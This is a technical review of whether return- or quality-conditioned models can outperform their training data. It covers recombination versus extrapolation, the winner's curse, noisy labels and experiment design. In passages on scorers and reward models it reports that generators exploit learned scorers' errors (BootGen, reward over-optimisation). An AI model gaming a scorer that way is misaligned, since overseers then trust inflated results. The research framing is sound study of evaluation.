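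In principle, a network could still succeed at A by extrapolating to the unseen request. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this by having programs steer a point around a wall to a goal. In the easy dataset, some recordings go up from the start and others go from the left side to the goal, so they overlap. RvS, whose only inputs are the current state and the requested return, did almost as well as dynamic programming. The hard dataset added recordings that go right from the start, away from the useful route, and RvS then did no better than filtered imitation. In the easy case, it had followed the most common behaviour until it reached a place where the request made sense. Decision Transformer failed even on the easy dataset.

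In *Free from Bellman Completeness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) turned the counterexample into theorems. For any method that chooses actions from only the current state and requested return, they construct a problem where the method falls at least half a point short of the best return, even though the environment is deterministic and the recordings include every action in every state. They build two environments with different rewards that produce identical records of states, returns and actions. The method cannot distinguish the environments from those records, so it must fail in at least one. A second theorem covers Decision Transformers, but it needs an assumption about how they behave on unfamiliar sequences.

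Their Point Maze experiment has a known ceiling. Half the recordings take a long detour to the goal, and the other half start on the short route but stop partway. The best possible path joins the start of a short-route recording to the end of a detour recording. The table gives average returns over four training runs.

| Data or method | Return |
|---|---|
| Average recorded episode | 40.7 |
| Best recorded episode | 71.8 |
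| Imitation of the top 10% | 54.0 ± 9.2 |
| Decision Transformer | 57.2 ± 4.1 |
| MOPO (practice inside a learned model of the maze) | 77.9 ± 41.9 |
| Zhou and colleagues' method | 91.5 ± 7.1 |

Their method takes a requested return, and its average is 27% above the best recorded episode. But it first learns how the maze responds to actions and how the recorded players behaved, then uses both to simulate new episodes. It keeps only those with a predicted return above 71.8 and trains the return-conditioned policy on them. The training data therefore already contain high returns before anyone requests one, and the request selects among episodes that the simulation has recombined from the recorded ones.

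Plain imitation can also recombine parts of its training data. In one of Zhou and colleagues' robot tasks, the arm has to close one drawer, open another and take out an object. Some recordings show only the drawers and others only the object, so none shows the whole task from the start. An imitator without return labels completed the task 61% of the time, Decision Transformer never did, and the full method reached 68%. The labels were clearly not necessary for success, though they may not have caused Decision Transformer's failure, since its architecture differed from the imitator's.

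The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that return-conditioned models may struggle to combine good fragments that never appeared together in one recording. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) lists several variants of Decision Transformer that other researchers built to overcome this weakness, for example by adding intermediate targets or relabelling the data with learned values. If one of these variants beats its data, recombination is the first explanation to check.

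Researchers disagree about what recombination requires. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (2024) treats it as generalising to pairs of states and goals that never occurred together, and argues that methods based on supervised learning should not be expected to do this even with unlimited data and very large networks. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* They compared agents that learn values from complete outcomes with agents that update each value from estimates of later ones, as dynamic programming does. Many researchers believe only the second kind can recombine.

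The agents had to carry boxes to targets on a grid. In one test, they practised with some boxes already in place and then had to move them all. Agents that learned from complete outcomes often did nearly as well as the others, and the size of the network mattered more than the kind of learning. In a second test, agents practised moving boxes only between neighbouring quarters of the board and then had to move them to the opposite quarter. Both kinds of agent got rapidly worse as the number of boxes grew. These agents learn by practice and receive a goal rather than a requested return, so the results don't contradict the theorems. But they suggest that a large network may recombine parts where a small one did not.

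### Image models and unseen combinations

Experiments with image generators can test extrapolation and recombination separately. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on simple shapes with numerical labels. To test size, they used training circles with whole-number radii from 5 to 20 pixels. The models drew in-between sizes correctly 96.8% of the time and sizes outside the range 51.5% of the time. Every training run succeeded up to a radius of 24 pixels and failed at 27 and above.

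They also plotted a baseline that draws the nearest size in the training data, as upper-tail selection would if asked for a larger circle. The model came closer to the requested size than this baseline at every radius outside the training range except 1 pixel, even where it missed the accuracy standard. The model did extrapolate, but only over a short distance, and size is a much simpler property than quality. Rotation was less predictable. Of ten training runs that differed only in random starting point, four handled every unseen angle and three failed badly near the angle furthest from the data.

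Models were better at combining skills in new ways, such as drawing a given shape in a given colour, when they were trained on a few examples each of many combinations rather than many examples each of a few. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) found that accuracy on unseen combinations fell as the researchers withheld more combinations from training, especially for spatial relations between objects.

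*Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (Soiffer, Squires and colleagues, 2026) studies a common way of combining requests. For each condition, a diffusion model learns the direction in which to change a noisy image to make it more probable. To get a couch and a coffee table, the experimenter adds the directions for "couch" and "coffee table" and subtracts the one for an ordinary room. Rooms with both objects were common in one set of training images and made up less than 2% of the other. With the second set, couches and coffee tables never appeared together in the sample images, and the rooms were severely warped. Couches and paintings sometimes appeared together, probably because they occupy different parts of a room.

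One test used simple two-dimensional distributions and measured the distance from the correct result. For a model trained on 10,000 samples, the distance was 0.07 when the combination lay within its data and 0.39 when it lay outside. Replacing the learned directions with exact ones from a formula reduced the second distance to 0.11. A correction procedure designed to improve the combining step raised the learned model's distance to 2.82 but left the exact version's at 0.11. Most of the error therefore came from what the network had learned about regions with little data. Soiffer and colleagues conjecture that no change to the sampling procedure can efficiently fix this in such settings, although they limit the claim to models with standard training.

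### Does recombination count as extrapolation?

Researchers define extrapolation differently. Soiffer and colleagues use the term when a model produces a new combination, because the target lies where the training data are thin or absent. This usage is reasonable. Chen and colleagues' data contained none of the new paths their model produced, and a user who wants a short route doesn't care whether its pieces appeared in the training data. A model that reliably joined the best opening, argument and ending from thousands of essays could write better than any of the people who wrote them.

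Sethi and colleagues count extrapolation and composition as separate abilities, which is useful for quality conditioning because the two should lead to different results. Composition is limited by the parts available, so a path made from recorded steps can't be shorter than the shortest path those steps allow, whatever return the user requests. If a model can instead extrapolate from how essays change as their grades rise, a request for a grade of 12 could produce sentences better than any in the data, and a request for 13 could improve them again.

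Whether an output counts as extrapolation or recombination depends on the size of the parts. A new English sentence counts as extrapolation if the parts are whole essays, but not if they are words, because its words have all been recorded before. The binary-sequence task in Hager and colleagues' experiments is a borderline case, because their network found a sequence better than any in its data, but each digit of it had probably appeared in some earlier sequence. Anyone claiming extrapolation therefore needs to specify the unit, such as a sentence, a move or a ten-step segment, before the experiment begins.

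Bortkiewicz and colleagues call a test closed if the whole solution can stay within states that occurred in training, and open if solutions are likely to pass through new ones. For example, an agent that carries several boxes across the board may drop one halfway and leave an arrangement it has never seen. The agent can pass a closed test by only joining familiar parts. In an open test it must also act well in unfamiliar states, which is closer to extrapolation but still not the same as continuing a trend in quality.

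### Vary the request and the temperature together

The basic control for error averaging is to measure achieved quality at every combination of several requested quality levels and several temperatures. The experimenter also tests an identical network, trained on the same data without labels, at each temperature.

The figures in this table are invented. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500.

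| Requested rating | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (network without labels) | 1150 | 1400 | 1620 |
| 1500 | 1420 | 1560 | 1660 |
| 2000 | 1450 | 1580 | 1660 |

The bottom right cell is 510 points above the top left, but the network without labels gains 470 points from lower temperature alone. At the lowest temperature, adding labels and requesting 1500 gains another 40 points, and raising the request to 2000 adds nothing. Comparing only the two corner cells would wrongly attribute all 510 points to the request. If the bottom right cell were 1800, the extra 140 points would be evidence for extrapolation, as long as they exceeded the error bars.

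The labels seem to help far more at a temperature of 1, where a request for 1500 adds 270 points. Both the label and a low temperature make blunders less likely, so once one has removed them, the other adds little. A higher request may also sharpen the network's probabilities, which would have the same effect as lowering the temperature. Comparing requests at the lowest temperature reduces this problem, because the model then plays its most likely move in every row.

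The control matters because Allie, with a request of about 2500, gained 124 points against strong opponents just by playing its most likely move instead of sampling. In any future test, a model given a request for 3500 would have to beat the version that plays its most likely moves.

Near-zero temperatures suit chess better than long texts, where always choosing the most likely word can make the writing repetitive. The grid should therefore include intermediate temperatures. It should also include averages, because a low temperature makes outputs more alike, which can raise a model's average while making the best of its 100 attempts worse.

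### Single sources and familiar segments

Training on data from a single source removes any gain that comes from different people's errors cancelling. It doesn't remove the gain from averaging out one person's random slips, as the single-expert theorem shows. A source that always gives the same output for the same input, such as a chess program with its randomness switched off, is a stricter choice. Even then, a network that can't memorise every position will average over similar ones and may smooth out some of the program's errors. So if the model beats a single source, the experimenter still needs the row without labels.

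When the same inputs recur in the data, the experimenter can directly measure how good the majority's choices are. In chess, the experimenter can find the recorded players' most popular move in each common position and have an engine rate it. If the model's moves are no better than the popular ones, averaging is enough to explain its strength in those positions. This check covers mostly openings and some endgames, because most middlegame positions occur only once.

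An experimenter can look for recombination by searching the training set for pieces of each output, as Chen and colleagues did with their paths. For text or proteins, the search finds the longest stretches that exactly match a training example and counts how many are needed to cover the output. The output is a copy if a single example covers it, and probably a recombination if two or three long stretches do. Robot movements almost never repeat exactly, so matching them requires a tolerance, and the result will depend on how loose it is. Failing to find long matches doesn't establish extrapolation, because a model can reword the pieces it joins.

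A stronger test uses the best possible recombination of the training data as the ceiling, instead of the best recorded episode. On Chen and colleagues' graph, that is the shortest route that uses only recorded steps, which a standard algorithm finds quickly. In Point Maze, it is roughly the return from following the recorded first half of the short route and then the last stretch of the detour. Nobody can calculate this ceiling for essays, but an editor could assemble essays from the best-graded introductions, arguments and endings in the training set, and the graders could score them alongside the model's.

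## Check the scores: noise, luck and judges that fail at the top

The comparisons so far have mostly treated the scores as accurate. Errors in the scores matter most at the top of the scale, where the ceiling is. Random error in the training labels usually sets the ceiling too high, which hides real gains. If a learned scorer overrates outputs unlike those it was trained on, its scores show gains that don't exist.

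### The highest score is usually a lucky one

In the invented dataset of 10,000 texts, the standard deviation is 10 for true quality and 5 for the scoring error. The recorded scores therefore have a variance of 100 + 25 = 125. True quality accounts for 100/125, or 0.8, of that variance, which statisticians call the reliability of the scores. The recorded scores have a standard deviation of 11.2, so the highest score is on average about 50 + 3.85 × 11.2 = 93.

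A text can score 93 because it is superb, or because it is very good and the grader erred in its favour. Very good texts are much more common than superb ones, so the grader probably erred. This is regression towards the mean. When quality and error both follow normal distributions,

expected true quality = mean + reliability × (recorded score − mean).

For the top-scoring text, this gives 50 + 0.8 × 43, or about 84. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) derives the same rule for using citation counts to measure a paper's scientific value, but replaces the reliability with the squared correlation between citations and value. If the correlation were 0.5, its square would be 0.25, so three quarters of a paper's lead in citations would not reflect greater scientific value.

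The best text in the dataset has an expected quality of 88.5, and it is often not the one with the top score. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares several definitions of the "winner's curse", the name for this kind of inflation in top results. One definition is the gap between the top score and the true quality of the text that received it, which is about 8.6 points here. Another is the gap between the top score and the quality of the truly best text, about 4.5 points. By either definition, the top score of 93 is too high a ceiling.

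Suppose a model's texts have an average true quality of 90. Over several hundred texts the scoring errors cancel, so the recorded average is also about 90. A researcher who compares that average with 93 will report that the model fell short of the best training text, even though the model's average text is better than the best text in a typical dataset of this size.

To correct for this, the researcher discards the scores of the 100 highest-scoring training texts and asks graders to score them again. The group's average will fall from about 80 to about 74, and the new average is unbiased because the new errors played no part in choosing the texts. The truly best text is almost certainly among the 100, and several new scores per text will usually identify it or one nearly as good. The chosen text then needs another set of scores, because picking the highest scorer again favours texts that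 graders scored too high by chance.

Having four graders score every text independently from the start also helps. The reliability of the average score rises to 0.94, the top recorded score falls to about 90, and the text that receives it has an expected quality of 87.

The model's best output needs to be rescored too. If the model's texts average 70 with a standard deviation of 8, the highest recorded score among 100 of them will be about 94, which appears to beat the dataset's top score of 93. But that output's expected true quality is 87. When rescored, it would be about 3 points ahead of the top-scoring training text and slightly behind the training text with the highest true quality.

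Label noise also flattens the curve of achieved quality against requested quality. A perfect learner asked for 93 writes texts like those that graders scored at 93, and the true quality of those texts averages 84. With these labels, if the learner's outputs are freshly scored, its curve has a slope of 0.8, so a shortfall of that size is not evidence that conditioning failed.

### How large the inflation gets

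*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model proposed four rewrites, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small set of questions. After many rounds, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on that set than on 600 other questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

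They also checked how much of a winning rewrite's lead over the other rewrites was real. When the lead was measured on 16 questions, the lead on other questions was between 1% and 51% as large, depending on the model and task. The regression formula predicted these shares fairly well, but it overestimated them somewhat when a few rewrites were disastrous, because the true effects were then not normally distributed.

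If luck raised the current instruction's score, that score can hide real improvements, just as a lucky training example can. The error in a measured gain is the new instruction's error minus the current one's, so an inflated current score lowers the measured gain of every later candidate compared with it. Hu and Tang's results are consistent with this. With 16 questions, the measured gains of rewrites that replaced an already selected instruction were 5.2 points too high, compared with the 9.7 points that their model predicted for fresh questions. It is less clear that any real improvements were rejected as a result, because few of the later rewrites were truly better than the instructions they would have replaced.

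Scoring the first and the current instruction on 64 questions not used for selection removed the average bias in the reported gain. Single estimates were still off by about 6 points, so measuring a small gain takes many fresh scores.

The same thing happens when researchers choose among trained models. Badanin picked the best of about 70 training runs of his chess model. The chosen model rated 1817 in one set of 1,000 games and 1776 in another. He attributes part of its lead in the first set to luck.

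### Returns that include luck

In a game with dice, the score is exact but partly a matter of luck, so the best recorded return can be a misleading ceiling. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, a gamble earns 1 point once in a hundred tries and otherwise nothing, while a safe action earns 0.99. The best recorded return is 1, so a model that always takes the safe action never reaches the ceiling, even though it scores 99 times as much as the gamble does on average. To rescore such a return, the experimenter has to repeat the recorded actions, or rerun the policy that chose them, and average the results.

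Brandfonbrener and colleagues give two more one-step examples. In the simpler one, the only action earns 1 point with a small probability, say 1%. A model asked for a score of 1 takes that action and averages 0.01. This is almost as far below the requested score as possible, but no model could have done better.

The other example shows that lowering the request doesn't always help. A good action pays 1 point 99% of the time, but the recorded player chooses it only 1% of the time. A bad action pays 1 point 1% of the time, and the player chooses it otherwise. Among the episodes that earned the point, half came from each action:

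0.01 × 0.99 = 0.99 × 0.01.

A model asked for a return of 1 therefore picks each action half the time and averages 0.5, although always choosing the good action would average 0.99. A model asked for 0, the only other return in the data, takes the bad action almost every time.

Russo, whose theorem describes the gain from imitating successes, explains what goes wrong over many steps. Successful episodes result partly from good actions and partly from lucky events. A policy trained on them copies the actions but, in Russo's words, "cannot re-create the luck". It then meets situations that the successful episodes avoided by chance, and it may have few examples of how to handle them. This doesn't happen in text generation, where each chosen word is simply added to the text. But a text can still score well because the grader happened to be generous, and a model trained on that text can't reproduce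 the grader's generosity.

### A high threshold is a different goal

People often apply success conditioning to graded results by counting every episode above some return as a success. Russo treats this as a proxy for the real goal, a high average return. For comparison, he defines a label that preserves that goal. With returns scaled between 0 and 1, an episode with a return of 0.7 counts as a success with probability 0.7. Imitating these successes improves the average return whenever the choice of action affects it.

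How a threshold compares depends on two quantities. At any state, the one-step gain from using the proxy, divided by the gain from the faithful label, equals

√(action-influence under the proxy / action-influence under the faithful label) × correlation,

where the action-influence measures how strongly the choice of action affects the chance of success. The correlation is between the actions' advantages under the proxy and under the real goal. A threshold can therefore help by separating the actions more sharply, but if the correlation turns negative, it makes the policy worse.

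Russo illustrates this with 100 levers that the source pulls equally often. One reliably gives a reward of about 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5 but often give close to 0 or close to 1. In the table's simplified version, all 99 have the same reward distribution, taken from the middle of Russo's range.

| What counts as a success | How often the new policy pulls the reliable lever | Average return |
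|---|---|---|
| No selection (the source) | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| Faithful label | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Return above 0.8 | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Return above 0.99 | 0.2% | 0.501 |

A threshold of 0.8 more than doubles the gain from the faithful label, because the reliable lever usually reaches it and the volatile ones usually don't. A threshold of 0.99 makes the policy worse than its source, because the reliable lever reaches it only 1.5% of the time, while a volatile one does so 6% of the time.

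The same can happen to a quality-conditioned model as the requested quality approaches the highest in the data. If the quality it achieves falls there, the experimenter should check whether the best recorded episodes came from choices with highly variable outcomes before concluding that the network generalises badly. Repeating some of those choices many times would show how much their outcomes vary.

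### Scorers that overrate unfamiliar outputs

In many experiments, the scorer is a neural network trained on scored examples. It gives the same output the same score every time, so scoring again with the same network doesn't correct its errors. If it overrates some kind of output that was rare in its training data, a model that produces many such outputs will appear to extrapolate.

In *Overconfident Oracles*, Surana, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) tested how much results in DNA and protein design depend on the scorer. They ran each of 12 design methods eight times and averaged the scores of the best of 128 designs from each run. They then trained the scoring network five times, changing only its random seed. For a fluorescent protein, three different methods came first under the five seeds. MINs, the quality-conditioned method from the *Design-Bench* comparison, ranked anywhere from first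 to fifth.

Changing the scorer's architecture had a larger effect. Two scorers ranked one method last of the 12 and another tenth, but a third scorer ranked them second and first. All three were standard choices in the field, so researchers who picked different scorers could have reached opposite conclusions about the same designs.

Agreement across seeds did not guarantee a correct ranking either. On a gene expression task, BootGen, which generates sequences conditioned on a score, came first under all five scorer seeds. Surana and colleagues attribute this to BootGen exploiting the scorer's unreliability on sequences unlike its training data. If they are right, all five versions of the scorer shared the same error, and quality conditioning's consistent win was partly due to it. They recommend adding measures of biological plausibility, which also reduces the number of unfamiliar sequences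 the scorer is used on.

As in the billboard problem, a model can be accurate on average and still be wrong about the option chosen with it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model uses randomised data to predict treatment outcomes accurately on average, and researchers choose a treatment with one part of the data and evaluate it with another. The chosen treatment still has a large predicted benefit but no real one, because it comes from a region with little data, where the model is wrong. Splitting the data doesn't help if both parts have little data in that region.

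Whether high scores remain informative depends on how the errors relate to quality. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), true quality keeps rising with the score if the errors are independent of true quality and very large errors are rare enough. This holds in the invented dataset, where each extra point of recorded score corresponds to 0.8 points of quality.

The paper also gives a counterexample. Suppose true quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scorer is exact for unusually good or bad texts, but for ordinary texts, those between −1 and 1, it adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality. A text that deserves a score of 6 is a one-in-a-billion rarity, while about one ordinary text in 500 gets a score that high by error. Nearly all texts that score 6 or more are therefore ordinary, with an average quality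 of about 0.4, and raising the threshold never brings the average above 1. (The paper gives its limit as 0, but direct calculation gives 1.)

### Errors at the top count most

The best-studied scorers of this kind are reward models, networks that predict which answers people will prefer and that developers use to train language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual pattern of over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps improving during training while quality, as judged by people or separate tests, eventually falls.

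Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show why a scorer's accuracy on the best answers matters so much. If the scorer ranks a model's possible answers from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), training against it multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by a factor proportional to exp(u/β), where a smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point. At β = 0.1, the top tenth of answers receives 63% of the total probability, and the bottom half less than 1%. A scorer that can't tell excellent answers from very good ones therefore does a lot of harm, even though misordering the worst half does almost none.

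That theory is about training against a scorer, but asking for the highest quality level has a similar effect, because it also concentrates the outputs near the top, where results depend most on how well the scorer ranks the best examples. The scorer's accuracy on the best few percent of held-out data is therefore a better figure to report than its overall accuracy. For outputs above the training range, there may be no examples to check the scorer on.

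### Three scorers for three jobs

An experiment should use one scorer to label the training data, a second to select outputs or settings, and a third to evaluate the results. Suppose the first scorer overrates long essays. A quality-conditioned model will learn to associate high grades with length, and will write very long essays when asked for a 12. If the same scorer evaluates those essays, it will overrate them too. Using the second scorer for the evaluation would also inflate the results, because some outputs will have been selected partly because that scorer happened to overrate them. This is known as the winner's curse.

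Two scorers are independent only if their errors are uncorrelated. Networks with the same architecture and overlapping training data may make the same errors, as the BootGen result suggests. A physical measurement, a game result or a group of expert readers is less likely to share those errors. A laboratory test of even a few dozen sequences would strengthen Hager and colleagues' protein result, in which FoldX supplied both the labels and the evaluation scores.

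Padmakumar and colleagues keep the judge separate from the scorer that guides their search, but the judge is more independent in some tasks than in others. On the protein ACE2, FoldX judges sequences that a neural network helped to select, so the two work on different principles. In the sentiment and virus-shell experiments, the judge has the same architecture as the guide but was trained on the full range of quality. The wider training is a real improvement, since the virus-shell judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with measured fitness on held-out data, but an error that comes from the shared architecture could still affect both.

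When the same model sets the training criteria and judges the results, its blind spots can affect both. In *Chasing the Tail*, GPT-4.1 wrote the grading criteria for training and also judged the final answers. Zhang and colleagues chose this deliberately, to avoid a mismatch of preferences between training and evaluation. On medical questions, refining the criteria raised the trained model's win rate against a reference model from 21.7% to 34.4%. The score on a separate benchmark with criteria written by experts also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351, which is better evidence that the answers improved.

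A different reward model still needs to be checked before it is used as the judge. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten leading reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The rankings differed substantially, even between models from the same developer, so a gain measured with one reward model may disappear with another. The reward models also overvalued common tokens, and their scores depended on how the question was framed.

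The experimenter can also plot the labelling scorer's and the independent scorer's ratings of the outputs against the requested level. If both curves rise past the ceiling, the gain is probably real, but if only the labelling scorer's does, the model has learned to produce what that scorer overrates. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the equivalent for reward models, where the gap between the optimised model's score and a held-out reference model's score measures over-optimisation.

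A synthetic test can show how large the gap between a judge's scores and actual quality might become. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes a set-up in which a large "gold" reward model replaces human judges and supplies the preferences used to train a smaller reward model. Because the gold model can score any output, researchers can see where the smaller model's ratings stop being useful. An experimenter could test quality labels the same way before paying for human graders.

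### Scales that run out

A bounded scale can hide a model's improvement. Suppose that, on an unbounded scale, a model's essays would average 10.8 with a standard deviation of 1. If the graders can't give more than 10, the recorded average is 9.88. A better model with a true average of 12 and the same standard deviation would be recorded at 9.99. The recorded improvement is only 0.11 grades instead of 1.2, so the curve of achieved against requested level flattens, just as upper-tail selection predicts.

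Padmakumar and colleagues' sentiment experiment leaves little room to exceed its highest target of 4.5, because ratings stop at 5. In Badanin's chess experiment, one measure was the share of castling moves made on the queenside when the prompt asked for it. That share was already 97.3% before the last stage of training and rose to 99.7% after it. He gave this measure only a fifth of the normal weight when ranking models.

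Grading by a list of criteria can also fail to separate the best answers. If a program awards points for each criterion met, an excellent answer and a very good one may both meet them all and tie. Zhang and colleagues addressed this by showing a language model two top-scoring answers and asking it to add criteria that separate them. Models trained with criteria refined on pairs of very good answers did better than models trained with criteria refined on pairs of merely good ones, both in win rate on the medical questions (26.5% against 22.4%) and in score on the expert-written benchmark (0.316 against 0.291).

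Sometimes the scale has room for higher scores, but the judge can't recognize the work that deserves them. A grader who plays chess at club level can't reliably tell a master's move from a grandmaster's, and may mark down the better one because its purpose isn't obvious. The experimenter can test a judge by introducing subtle flaws into the best available examples and checking how often the judge prefers the originals. If the judge doesn't reliably prefer them, a plateau in its scores is not evidence that the model has reached its limit.

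Pairwise comparison removes the upper limit of the scale. The judge sees two essays and says which is better, so an essay that deserves a 12 can beat one that deserves an 11 even if both would receive the maximum score of 10. In the earlier example, an error-free judge would prefer the better model's essay in about 80% of pairs. A test of extrapolation would naturally compare the model's essays with the best training examples, chosen with fresh scores.

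The result still depends on the judge. If the judge identifies the better essay only 60% of the time, the 80% shrinks to 56%, and it takes nearly 300 pairs to put that two standard errors above an even split. The judge's biases also affect the result. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* notes that people tend to prefer longer answers, that reward models pick up the same preference, and that researchers have widely adopted evaluations that control for length. A model that responds to a request for a high score by writing more could win most of its comparisons without writing better. It helps to match the essays for length and to show each pair in both orders.

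### Chess ratings depend on the opponents

Chess ratings come from pairwise results, so they have no fixed maximum, but a single opponent can still impose one in practice. Badanin calculated a model's rating from its score S against a version of the engine Stockfish set to a strength of 2000:

rating = 2000 + 400 × log₁₀(S/(1 − S)).

A score of 99% gives a rating of 2798 and 99.9% gives 3200, so nine extra points in 1,000 games raise the rating by about 400. One program with search was rated 3009 (95% interval 2906 to 3287). A model that far above its opponent could improve a lot without measurably changing its results.

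Allie's measured strength rose when it played stronger opponents, and Badanin's results show that the kind of opponent also matters. His strongest base model, CHSM8-Player-Base, rated 1890 against Stockfish, while another chess model, Otter, rated 2021. Based on these ratings, Badanin's model should have scored about 32% against Otter, but it scored 56% over 1,000 games. Against ChessLFM with search, which rated 2001, it should have scored about 35% but scored 57.5%.

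The weakened engine plays strong moves and inserts deliberate mistakes, so a rating against it partly measures how well a model handles that particular mixture. Badanin therefore pooled all 64,746 games he had run, among 20 players, and fitted a single strength to each player. In this fit, a player with strength r₁ is expected to score

1/(1 + 10^(−(r₁ − r₂)/400))

against a player with strength r₂, and the fitting procedure finds the strengths that best explain all the results together. It fixes Stockfish at 2000. The table shows some of the players whose ranks changed.

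| Player | Rating against Stockfish | Rank | Pooled rating | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otter | 2021 | 8 | 1972 | 11 |
| ChessLFM with search | 2001 | 9 | 1969 | 12 |
| CHSM8-Player-Base | 1890 | 12 | 2006 | 9 |
| ChessFormer, trained on games up to 1500 | 1733 | 16 | 1642 | 17 |
| Maia-2 | 1657 | 19 | 1814 | 14 |

Maia-2 gained 157 points and ChessFormer lost 91, reversing their order, but the top seven ranks stayed the same. The pooled ratings also have a weakness, because the other public models never played each other and are linked only through Stockfish and Badanin's models. Badanin also warns that a single number can't describe results where player A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the error margins are too narrow.

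The ChessFormer row shows how this could produce a false claim of extrapolation. In the original experiment, this version did not exceed its cut-off of 1500. Comparing Badanin's 1733 with that cut-off would suggest that the model beat its best sources by 233 points, and using the pooled rating would suggest a margin of 142. But neither rating is on the Lichess scale, as Badanin states for his own. To compare a model with the players in its data, the experimenter has to have the model play rated people on the same site, or first have the engine opponents play there, so that the model's and the players' ratings are on one scale.

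## Run the test on language models

A chess experimenter can find out which games a model trained on and how strong the players were. With a large language model this is usually impossible, because developers rarely publish the training text, and even a public collection is too large for people to grade. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 160 billion tokens of public web text. If a document averages 1,000 tokens, that is 160 million documents, and grading one a minute without a break would take a reader about 300 years. A classifier could grade them all, but it would make the scoring errors already described.

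Ordinary text also contains hidden quality labels. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, describe a model trained on a mixture of Wikipedia and Reddit that has to infer from the context which source it is reading. The same reasoning applies to grades. A model without labels infers the grade g, so its prediction is

p(next word | context) = Σ p(next word | context, g) × p(g | context),

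where the sum runs over all grades. A well-written prompt is therefore already a request for good writing. Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, found a striking case in GitHub Copilot, a program that completes code. They had it finish a database function and checked the result for a well-known security flaw. When the file already contained a similar function without the flaw, none of 18 completions had it. When the file contained a function with the flaw, 17 of 18 did. Neither file included a request for good or bad code, so a control without labels is only fair if it gets exactly the same prompts.

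Many prompts also have no best human answer to compare the model's answer with. A new essay question has no human answers until someone pays people to write them, and how good the best one is then depends on who was hired.

Finally, the models that most people use have been trained further after pretraining, often with reinforcement learning, which can reward a successful output even if nobody ever wrote anything like it. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that no person had proved, but reinforcement learning and long searches could explain those results without any contribution from a request for high quality, so they do not settle the question.

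### A feasible experiment

Using a base model (one that has only been pretrained) with public training data can avoid most of these problems. Gao and colleagues have released their models, data and code, so one of their 1.6-billion-parameter models is a candidate.

The scored corpus could be computer programs, because a machine can measure how fast they run. For *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (2023), Shypula, Madaan and colleagues collected 77,967 training pairs of slower and faster C++ programs from 1,474 contest problems. They timed the programs on a simulated processor, where a program takes the same time on every run. But when they timed 500 pairs of identical programs on a real machine, using a tool designed for precise measurement, the second program appeared 12% faster on average and 91% faster in the top 5% of pairs.

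The experimenter would label each program by its speed relative to the median human solution to the same problem, so a program labelled 2 is twice as fast as the median. A ratio is better than a rank because nothing can rank above first. The experimenter would then delete every program labelled above 3, search the pretraining text for copies of the deleted programs, and fine-tune the model (train it further) on the rest. A model trained only on web text would probably need extra training on public code before fine-tuning. The test would use new problems for which people have written programs that score above 3, so the experimenter knows the requested speed is possible.

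| Arm | Fine-tuning data | Request | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| High request | all remaining programs, with labels | 4, 6 or 10 | one sample |
| Top observed request | same model | 3 | one sample |
| Filtered imitation | fastest 10% of the remaining programs, no labels | none | one sample |
| Low temperature | all remaining programs, no labels | none | most likely program |
| Best of n | same model as the row above | none | fastest correct program of n samples |

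The first three arms should also run at a low temperature. Otherwise, the high request could score lower than the fourth arm merely because sampling adds mistakes.

The best-of-n arm measures how many unlabelled programs it takes for the best of them to match a single program from the high-request arm. Suppose the high-request program beats the best of eight half the time. A model that picked at random from the top 19% of the unlabelled model's outputs would do equally well, so the request has made fairly common outputs more common. If it takes the best of 1,000 to match the high-request program, the model would have to be picking from the top 0.16%, which would be much more surprising but still wouldn't rule out selection.

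### How many comparisons it takes

Suppose the high request really beats one of the other arms in 55% of pairs. If quality is normally distributed with the same spread in both arms, this is a difference of 0.18 standard deviations, or 1.8 points in the invented dataset. To have an 80% chance of detecting it with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the experimenter needs

n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)]² / (0.55 − 0.50)² = 783

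independent pairs. The figure 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms, and 0.842 sets the 80% chance of detection. A 90% chance takes 1,047 pairs.

Evidence for extrapolation requires the high request to beat all four other arms. Each comparison needs 1,294 independent pairs to have a 95% chance of succeeding. The chance that all four succeed is then at least 80%.

Pairs from the same problem are not independent, since one arm may use a trick that works every time on that problem. If each problem supplies m pairs whose results have a correlation of ρ, the test needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many pairs as it would if they were independent. Shypula and colleagues' test set has 978 programs but only 41 problems. With a correlation of 0.2, those programs provide as much information as about 175 independent pairs, enough to reliably detect only a win rate of about 61% or more. A new test set with eight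 pairs for each of 390 problems would be large enough for all four comparisons.

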